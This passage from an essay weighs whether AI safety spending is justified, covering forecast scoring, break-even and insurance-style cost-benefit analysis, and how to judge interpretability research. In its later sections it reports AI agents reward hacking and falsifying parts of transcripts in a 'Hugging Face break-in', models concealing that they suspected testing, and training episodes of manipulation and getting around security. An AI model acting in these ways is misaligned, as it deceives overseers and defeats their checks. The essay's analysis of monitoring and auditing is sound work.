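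Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the *log score* as the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. The *Brier score*, for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

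Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 3%:

| Forecast | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 3% | −0.030 | −3.51 | 0.0009 | 0.941 |

If one forecaster gives catastrophe a 3% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurs, their log scores differ by 0.029. Two forecasters who gave 60% and 80% to an election result that came true would have log scores that differ by 0.29. That gap is about ten times as large, even though the catastrophe forecasts differ thirtyfold. With the Brier score, the election gap is about 130 times as large.

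The likelihood ratio is just as small, so an observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should be 50.7% confident in the lower one after no catastrophe occurs. To reach 95%, the observer would need about 100 separate questions on which the two forecasters disagreed in the same way and nothing happened. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 30 to 1.

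The Brier score can rank the worse forecaster higher. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event happens one time in ten, and a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better average score than one who always says 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that, with the log score, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The number is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference in their scores. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 100,000, and if every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

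Skill at forecasting rare events can be measured when there are many such events to forecast. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), for instance, examines cases with 2,000 to 20,000 forecasts, each for an event with a 0.1% chance. But nobody can collect a thousand independent questions about AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting earthquakes may not carry over to forecasting them.

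### Deciding without a reliable number

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision about a danger still assumes something about its probability, even if nobody states a number. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger is too small, or too hard to reduce, to be worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader of their essay asks how they can know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

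A range of estimates can settle some choices. The two camps in the 2023 project ended with risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%. If a measure is worth its cost at a risk of 0.05%, both camps should support it, and if it is worth its cost only above 30%, both should reject it. Which camp is right matters only for the measures in between. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That last condition is too strict. It would rule out most fire insurance, which is worth buying only because the risk of fire is not negligible.

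Uncertainty about who is right doesn't justify using the lower figure. Someone who gives the worried camp's 20% a one-in-twenty chance of being correct, and otherwise accepts 0.12%, should act on a risk of about 1.1%, nearly all of which comes from the view they think is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the one-in-twenty is another guess, and that such averaging lets anyone influence policy by naming a frightening enough number. The averaging is reasonable only if the worried camp has arguments that deserve some weight.

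Their objection is also narrower than their title suggests. They say that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, and that only governments owe the public a justification it can examine. Much of the money for catastrophe-focused research has come from private foundations, which don't force anyone to give up anything. The objection applies more strongly to public grants, and most strongly to laws.

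A forecast of the total risk is not the number a funder most needs, because a low forecast may already assume that safety research succeeds. Another reader of the essay points out that we might put the chance of extinction by asteroid near zero because we expect to deflect any asteroid that threatens us, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Some tournament participants likewise gave low estimates partly because they expected regulation to work.

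### Judging the estimate behind an old grant

The disaster-free record is far too short to test a forecast of a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, but a reviewer can still ask whether a funder was reasonable to rely on such a figure at the time. In late 2022, informed estimates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to about 12% by 2100. A funder who assumed 50% by 2030 or a critic who assumed zero would have needed an unusually good argument.

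Where the estimate came from also matters. The worried experts in the 2023 project were recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research and also paid for the project. Their 20% was useful for studying the disagreement, but a foundation that based its budget on it would have been relying on people chosen because they were worried. A careful funder would also have recorded the superforecasters' 0.38% and checked whether the grant still made sense at that figure.

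When the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent extinction, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI unlikely. This makes it harder to argue that only people with extreme estimates of the risk would have funded the work. It doesn't show that the money would have done more good there than on malaria nets, which were not among the options.

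Reasonable estimates also go out of date. In 2022, a funder could have justified planning around the superforecasters' expectation that AI would progress slowly. By the autumn of 2025, that expectation had proved wrong on all four tests of AI ability, and a funder needed a new reason to keep relying on it.

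## How much risk reduction would justify the spending?

A funder who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still needs to know what the research costs and how much of the risk it might remove. The cost is easier to estimate, although published figures cover only part of it.

### What the research costs

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organization's commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These sums include computer security and the training of new researchers. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal list, adds ten other funders, and its figures total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

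These totals are rough. Several entries are guesses, and some money appears twice in the list because funders give to one another. A commitment can also cover several years, as with the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for the research group Epoch AI.

Governments spend much less. In October 2025, the British science ministry published plans to give the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, at $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027.

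The largest gap is what AI companies spend. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) described the companies' investment in safety staff as "looking like a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. But a small share of a company's budget can still be a large sum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would be $8 billion, more than four times what all the funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026, though spread over more years.

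Some company spending is also hard to classify. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion of subsidised AI tools, training and support for people who defend essential services from cyberattacks. This spending might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also prevent ordinary cyberattacks and bring OpenAI new users.

Budgets also understate the value of the talent used. If a researcher who could earn $1 million at an AI company takes a $200,000 job at a non-profit, the grant records show $200,000, but society gives up whatever the researcher would have produced at the company.

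Anyone judging the past decade's research should use the older, much smaller spending totals. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted *New York Times* column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. That is less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for that year, probably because the estimate uses a narrower definition.

### How many attacks would justify the guards?

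John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, faced a similar problem when they asked whether the United States was spending too much on counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use four quantities: the likelihood of a successful attack (p), the losses it would cause (L), the share of the risk that a security measure removes (R) and the cost of the measure (C). The measure is worth its cost if

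p × L × R > C.

*Break-even analysis* finds how large the quantity that is hardest to estimate would have to be for a measure's benefits to equal its costs. If that value is implausibly large, the measure costs too much, even though nobody knows the true value.

Mueller and Stewart (2011) report in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after September 2001 than it would have at the earlier rate. They put the increase at about $75 billion a year and chose assumptions that favoured the spending. As they explain in Nieman Watchdog, they assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk. They then credited the new spending with removing another 45 percentage points, leaving 5% of the original risk.

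Suppose each attack would do $100 million of damage, roughly what the car bomb that failed in Times Square in 2010 might have done. The new spending then breaks even at

$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year,

or more than four a day. Nobody thought that terrorists would otherwise have managed anything close to that, so Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was excessive.

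The conclusion depends on the size of the attack. If an attack costs $200 billion, roughly the losses of September 11, the spending breaks even at a rate of one attack every 14 months. For a nuclear explosion costing $5 trillion, the break-even rate is one every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of "probability neglect", or focusing on the worst case without asking how likely it is. The same criticism would apply to an AI funder who described extinction in detail but never gave a probability.

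### A break-even calculation for AI

For AI, the most useful quantity to solve for is the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a programme is worth its cost. Take a research programme that costs $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe that would destroy 30% of the world's output for one year. If output is $110 trillion, the loss is $33 trillion. The programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe that year by

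$1 billion / $33 trillion = 1 in 33,000.

This treats every dollar as equally valuable. Economists usually represent the greater value of money in hard times with the utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is risk aversion, as before. If normal consumption is 1, the harm from a fall to 0.7, measured in ordinary-year dollars, is

[0.7^(1−γ) − 1] / (γ − 1).

With γ at 3.5, this is (2.44 − 1)/2.5, or 0.576. Losing 30% of output therefore does as much harm as losing 57.6% would if every dollar mattered as much as in an ordinary year. The first dollar lost counts as $1 and the last as about $3.50, averaging $1.92. This raises the total from $33 trillion to $63 trillion, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 63,000.

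These are absolute reductions. How demanding they are depends on the size of the hazard:

| Yearly hazard without the research | Share the research must remove, all dollars equal | Share it must remove, γ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.001% | more than all of it | more than all of it |

Someone who puts the yearly hazard at 1% can support the research even if they expect it to reduce the risk only slightly. At 1 in 100,000, they should reject the programme even if it would eliminate the risk, unless the losses would be larger or the benefits would last longer than assumed. Both are possible. If the losses continued for ten years, the required reduction would fall to about a tenth of its original size. The same would be true if the research kept lowering the risk for ten years after it was funded.

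Break-even analysis is less decisive here than it was for counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart could compare their break-even figure of 1,667 attacks a year with the number terrorists had attempted. But if the hazard is 1% a year without the programme, the programme only has to reduce it to 0.997% to break even, and no one could detect a change that small from a record of disasters.

### Research as crash insurance

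Like insurance, safety research helps in the cases where people would otherwise be much poorer, though it prevents the loss instead of compensating them for it. Suppose two programmes each cost $1 billion a year. The first makes AI products more reliable and saves their users $660 million every year. The second lowers the yearly chance of the 30% loss by 1 in 50,000, which is also worth $660 million a year on average if all dollars count equally. On that basis, neither is worth its cost. With γ at 3.5, however, the second is worth about $1.27 billion a year, because a dollar matters more to people when they are poorer.

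The second programme changes the outcome in only one year in 50,000 on average. A reviewer looking for visible savings would conclude that the full $1 billion was wasted in almost every year. Crash insurance looks just as bad in calm periods, but the investor who bought a new put option every quarter was not making a mistake if a dollar in a crash was worth nearly eight times as much as usual.

This argument is weaker if AI makes everyone rich before it causes a disaster. If consumption doubles and then falls by 30%, the loss is $66 trillion, but people are still 40% better off than they are today, and a dollar matters less to them. With γ at 3.5, the loss is equivalent to only $11 trillion today, so a $1 billion programme has to lower the risk by 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 63,000. A funder who expects an AI boom should not apply the insurance premium automatically. The same reasoning doesn't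 carry over to deaths, because people tend to pay more to protect their lives as they get richer.

### Jones's model of extinction

Lost output is also a poor measure of the harm from extinction, since nobody would be left to bear the loss. Economists instead ask how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

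The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when money removes only part of it, Jones builds a model with these baseline assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left.
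- People care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
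| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These fractions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure the chance that spending is worthwhile in the real world.

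This version of the model also appears to mistakenly count only one year of the cost, although the spending lasts ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In return, the chance of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life.

Charging for all ten years reduces the best budget at the baseline values to zero, because the first dollar of spending buys only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation justifies spending a little under 3% of GDP a year even at a risk of 1%. The model can still support very large budgets, but only with a higher risk, more concern for future people or more effective spending than Jones's baseline assumes.

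That baseline is pessimistic about small budgets. If it applied to the whole world, $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 32 million. The first billion dollars of research might do much better, because researchers can begin with the most promising ideas. The corrected model is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a trillion-dollar programme than to doubt the research that funders have paid for.

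### When the worst cases decide the answer

Some calculations give a much less stable answer. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. It assumes a utility function like the one above, in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also assumes a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have limited data on an unfamiliar system, because it could be far more volatile than it has looked so far. Under these two assumptions, the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar can be infinite, in which case society should be willing to give up almost everything it has today to secure that dollar.

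The power law that Barro and Liao used for economic disasters shows how this happens. Their option formula works only if the power-law exponent α exceeds γ. Suppose instead that α is 3 and γ is 3.5, with the smallest disaster still a fall of about 9%. We can work out how much a dollar is worth on average in a disaster if we ignore every disaster beyond some limit:

| Largest fall in consumption counted | Average value of a dollar in a disaster |
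|---|---|
| 90% | $17 |
| 99% | $71 |
| 99.99% | $790 |

About 1 disaster in 750 is worse than a 90% fall, and about 1 in 750,000 is worse than a 99% fall. These cases are almost unobservable, but they determine the answer, and the value grows without limit as we include worse ones.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's risk aversion and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. People with such preferences would give up nearly everything they own to avoid a minuscule chance of having nothing, and nobody lives that way. Nordhaus seems right about this. But as Weitzman recognised, limiting how bad the worst outcome can be doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because the result then depends heavily on where we set the limit.

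One possible limit on the loss from extinction is the value of the lives of everyone now alive. If each life is valued at $1 million, which is less than the American figure because most of the world is poorer, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. A $1 billion programme would then break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 8 million.

Counting future people can make the required risk reduction almost arbitrarily small. If extinction also prevented a million future lives for every person alive today, and we valued them equally, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 8 trillion. Supporters of almost any project could claim a reduction that small, even if the project had the opposite aim, such as speeding up AI to reach a safer world sooner. The same calculation would justify both projects, so it can't help a funder choose between them.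 A funder can check for this problem by leaving out future generations and the most extreme losses and seeing whether the grant still looks worthwhile.

### More than one catastrophe

Deciding how much to spend is also harder when several disasters compete for the same budget. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society should sometimes leave a catastrophe unaddressed even though averting it would be worth the cost if it were the only one.

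Imagine ten independent catastrophes. People would give up 20% of their consumption permanently to avert any one of them, and averting it would cost 12%. Considered alone, each project passes easily. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the best set of projects is the one with the largest value of

(1 + sum of B) / (product of (1 + K)),

where B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 for each catastrophe averted, K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1, w is the share of consumption people would pay and τ is the share it would cost. With γ at 2, B is 0.25 and K is 0.136. The formula gives 1.100 for averting one catastrophe, 1.193 for three, 1.199 for four and 1.187 for five. Society should therefore avert four and live with the other six.

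One reason is that every project people pay for leaves them with less to spend, so giving up the next 12% hurts more. The other is that each disaster they avert makes them expect a richer future, so they gain less from averting another.

The first reason hardly matters at the current scale of AI safety research, since $1.8 billion is about 0.0016% of world output. It would matter for a budget like Jones's 15.8%, especially if people working on pandemics and nuclear war could make equally good cases for similar shares.

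The second reason can have the opposite effect for extinction. Preventing an AI from killing everyone is worth less if a pandemic will probably kill everyone soon afterwards, so work that reduces one of these dangers makes work on the other more valuable. Jones mentions that other existential risks would enter his model this way, but expects the effect to be minor if those risks are small.

### What else the money could do

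Even if research is worth its cost, another use of the money may do more good. Mueller and Stewart made this point about individual security programmes. *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (Conversable Economist, 2014) quotes their observation that air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism budget. An agency could therefore move money from the first two to the third without spending more.

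For a philanthropist, malaria nets and similar health programmes set a demanding standard. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has put the cost of saving a life through its recommended charities at roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many on average by preventing extinction, a $1 billion programme has to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000. Using the tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2022, the requirements for a one-year benefit are:

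| Standard for a $1 billion programme | Fall in risk needed | Share of the year's risk, if 0.38% by 2100 | Share of the year's risk, if 3% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth its cost at $1 million a life | 1 in 8 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| As good as saving lives for $5,000 each | 1 in 40,000 | 51% | 6.5% |

The research can easily be worth its cost and still be a worse use of money than bed nets. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the research would have to remove half of it in a year to match nets. At the effectiveness assumed in Jones's baseline, $1 billion of research would save about 250 lives on average, while the same money spent on nets would save about 800 times as many.

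If the research's benefits lasted ten years, the required shares would be about a tenth as large. Counting future generations would lower them further, and so would counting catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise them, because health charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

The value of spending the money elsewhere also changes. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its funding threshold in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six. The last dollar it gives therefore does about a quarter less good than before, so every other cause compares slightly better. Money taken from AI safety also might not go to health. Coefficient Giving greatly increased its spending on both in 2026, so the realistic alternative to some of its AI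 grants may have been saving the money for later.

Work on the present harms of AI is harder to compare because few estimates exist of what an extra dollar achieves. Break-even analysis can at least show what its supporters need to demonstrate. Suppose a $10 million project tries to improve how chatbots respond to suicidal users. It is worth its cost if it prevents one death, valued at $10 million, but it would have to prevent 2,000 to do as much good as the same spending on bed nets. If it prevented 100 deaths, a catastrophe-focused project with the same budget would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 80 million to do as much good.

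An outside funder should also consider who else would pay for the work. AI companies already have a reason to fix harms that lead customers to sue them. They have less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the losses would fall on other people and a company can lose no more than everything it owns. This favours philanthropic spending on preventing catastrophes over spending on product reliability. But it doesn't favour preventing catastrophes over preventing the harms that Müller and Spielkamp describe, such as discrimination, since the victims of a biased hiring or welfare system are often not the customers who bought it either.

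### Too much or too little?

The case that funders spend too much is strongest for the most recently added money. When a budget nearly triples in a year, the added projects are likely to be worse on average than the ones the funder chose first. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the field is short of people to assess projects rather than money. A commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Someone from Coefficient Giving replied that groups can have worthwhile ways to spend more that are still "not above our ROI bar on the current margin".

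Some of the projects may also do harm. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 40,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, for example by helping a company build more powerful systems. The expected reduction is 1 in 200,000, a fifth of what the funder would get by counting only the good outcome. Another commenter on the recruitment post thought that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

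The case that funders spent too little is stronger for earlier years. Coefficient Giving's $168 million in AI grants in 2024 would have saved about 34,000 lives if it had gone to health charities instead. To match that, the grants had to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 240,000. If the benefit lasted only a year, the grants had to remove about 1% of that year's risk using the experts' median forecast, or 9% using the superforecasters'. If it lasted ten years, they had to remove about 0.1% or 0.9% of the risk over that period. A critic can reject the grants by arguing that the risk was much lower than even the superforecasters thought, or that the research achieved almost nothing.

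Timing adds to the case for having spent more in 2020. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. If that is true in 2026, when funders are struggling to find enough people to assess grants, it was probably also true in 2020. Spending a few million dollars more on training researchers and grantmakers then might have made it easier to spend $1 billion well now.

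## How can the research itself be judged before any catastrophe?

A $1 billion programme can be worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million, but nobody can observe a change that small. Reviewers have to judge the programme by what its researchers produced along the way. They can check whether the researchers predicted failures that later appeared in a milder form, and whether the work narrowed the uncertainty about the danger, including by showing that part of it was small. They can also check whether developers adopted the researchers' tools or rules, and whether someone else would have produced the same things anyway. A programme could do well on all these tests without having prevented anything, but it would be hard to defend if it had failed them all after ten years.

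### Predicting the milder failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others, included among its problems *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) described the Hugging Face break-in as an unusually stark case of reward hacking, because the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

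How much credit the researchers deserve depends on what their critics expected at the time. Programmers had already seen simple learning systems exploit loopholes in how they were scored. If the researchers would have given their prediction a 90% chance of coming true and sceptics 50%, its success favours the researchers' view by only 1.8 to 1.

A reviewer should also count the field's misses, because remembering only the cleaning robot would repeat the mistake of the historian who studied only the surviving stock markets. Nine of the 17 specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. One of them, Alex Turner, objected to the claim in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that a system trained with rewards will inevitably try to seize control of the reward itself. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that early writers had expected an agent that would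 reason its way to intelligence from first principles, whereas the systems that arrived got most of their ability from huge amounts of training data.

### A search that found good news

Research can be useful by showing that a danger is small, as it did with asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. Astronomers reached that level around 2010 and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid one to ten kilometres across hitting the Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. He puts it at only 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and know their paths.

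The telescopes didn't move any asteroids, but if they had found one on course to hit Earth, people would have had decades to act. Suppose an impact would kill a billion people, and engineers with that much warning would have an even chance of deflecting the asteroid. The survey had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of finding one due to hit this century, so it saved about 79,000 lives on average. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search, or roughly $50 million over a dozen years. That is a little over $600 per life saved, much less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets.

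Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would have found the danger. Astronomers estimate how complete a survey is partly by checking how often it detects asteroids they already know about. AI researchers can similarly plant a hidden objective in a model and ask auditors to find it, as in the exercise where three of the four teams succeeded. If auditors who find 75% of planted objectives find nothing in a new model, someone who had thought it 10% likely to have a harmful hidden objective should lower that estimate to 2.7%. If the auditors find only 10% of planted objectives, that person should lower it only to 9.1%.

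The method has limits. Objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than ones researchers plant. An audit's results may also be outdated within months if the AI company replaces the model, whereas astronomers can predict a large asteroid's path for about a century.

### The countries that did little about Y2K

Unlike asteroids, Y2K offers a rough comparison group. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less, and their banks and power stations kept working too. Most of the roughly 1.5 million small American businesses that had done nothing also kept working. On the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls from firms with computer trouble, no more than usual.

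The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary. Critics like him also pointed out that many faults should have appeared during 1999, as companies began to handle dates in 2000, but few serious ones did.

The US Senate committee that reviewed the episode disagreed, and called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Countries that started late often depended less on computers, and they could use solutions that others had already paid for. An Italian bank that ran software repaired by an American supplier, for example, had some protection. Some faults also went unfixed and did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

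Tests gave better evidence. Engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a system, watch it fail, repair it and watch it work, which showed directly what would have happened to that system without the repair. Large connected systems probably needed the work, while a shop with one computer could have waited for a fault and fixed it then. AI safety projects are likely to vary just as much in how necessary they are. Comparisons between careful and careless AI companies will also understate the value of the research if the careless ones have copied the careful ones' methods.

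### What interpretability researchers hoped for

Interpretability is a good field for these tests because many of its supporters said in advance what they hoped to achieve. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could make sense of them. Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, was one of the first to try systematically. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the most ambitious hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

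Six of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* favoured interpretability research and two opposed it. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only fairly reliable way to find out whether a model was being deceptive. Ajeya Cotra thought that testing a model's behaviour from outside might provide up to 85% of what was needed. She said people hoped interpretability would provide all of it, but they had "no traction" and perhaps not enough time. In 2025 Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

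### What they have achieved

The early tools for interpreting models were slow and incomplete. A single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated ideas, so researchers trained a second network to separate a model's activations into "features" that each represent one idea. They then traced how some features led to others. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its tracing method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

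A newer method translates activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information. But the training doesn't specifically reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

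In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method also did well in a test where automated auditors had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This partly answers the sceptical commenter on Matthews's essay, who suspected that the successful teams in the earlier auditing exercise had simply searched the training files for malicious instructions.

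Anthropic has also used features to monitor models during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of the company's safety reports, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. These included episodes of manipulation and of getting around security. In one, a feature linked to guilt became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

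| What specialists hoped for in 2023–24 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Auditing models before release | Anthropic does this and has found problems |
| Monitoring models in use | Anthropic does this, but only as a secondary defence |
| Explaining serious failures | Anthropic does this for its own incidents |
| Knowing for certain whether a model is honest | Nobody can do this |

Interpretability seems to have played no part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the word "interpretability" appears in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one. The investigators relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning, although the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved. An outside funder could therefore conclude that interpretability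 has produced useful tools, but that most evidence of their use comes from one company, which also developed many of them.

### Was the change of direction an admission of waste?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and in August Turner and colleagues were still studying one of the obstacles in a single-layer network, whereas commercial models have dozens of layers.

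Lindsey also gives two reasons other than disappointment. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. The incidents of 2026 created a need for people who could work out what a model had been "thinking" when it misbehaved.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had been influenced by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers had a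 specific question about a current model and could make progress on it without understanding the whole network.

A research goal can be a good bet even if researchers later give it up. It should be judged by whether it was worth trying given what people knew at the time, whether the researchers stopped when the evidence turned against it, and whether the attempt produced anything useful. The features that flagged bad behaviour during training came from the ambitious programme, so that attempt had some value. Anthropic changed course about a year after DeepMind, and Cotra had expressed doubts well before either did. A critic could fairly say that the field was a year or two slow to stop, but it also made sense for two large teams not to abandon the same idea at once.

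Whether the new direction is right depends partly on what kind of problem AI safety is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety with older problems using rough estimates, many of them generated by AI models. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, of which only 500 to 1,200 went into the science of thermodynamics and most went into inspections, better valves and safety codes. If AI is similar, researchers should spend most of their time on practical tools. But if safety depends on one idea nobody has had yet, much of the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years spent so far may have been wasted, and working to an 18-month horizon would make that idea harder to find. The author finds the second possibility somewhat implausible, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions.

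On the evidence so far, the change looks more like learning than an admission of waste.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Matthews argued that the people who worried about AI early "have been right a lot". He cited the general rise of AI and the predictions that Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about 2025. He said those predictions were very accurate, and that their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. The sceptic in the comments accepted that the worriers had been right about AI's progress, but thought that companies would have done the same research without them.

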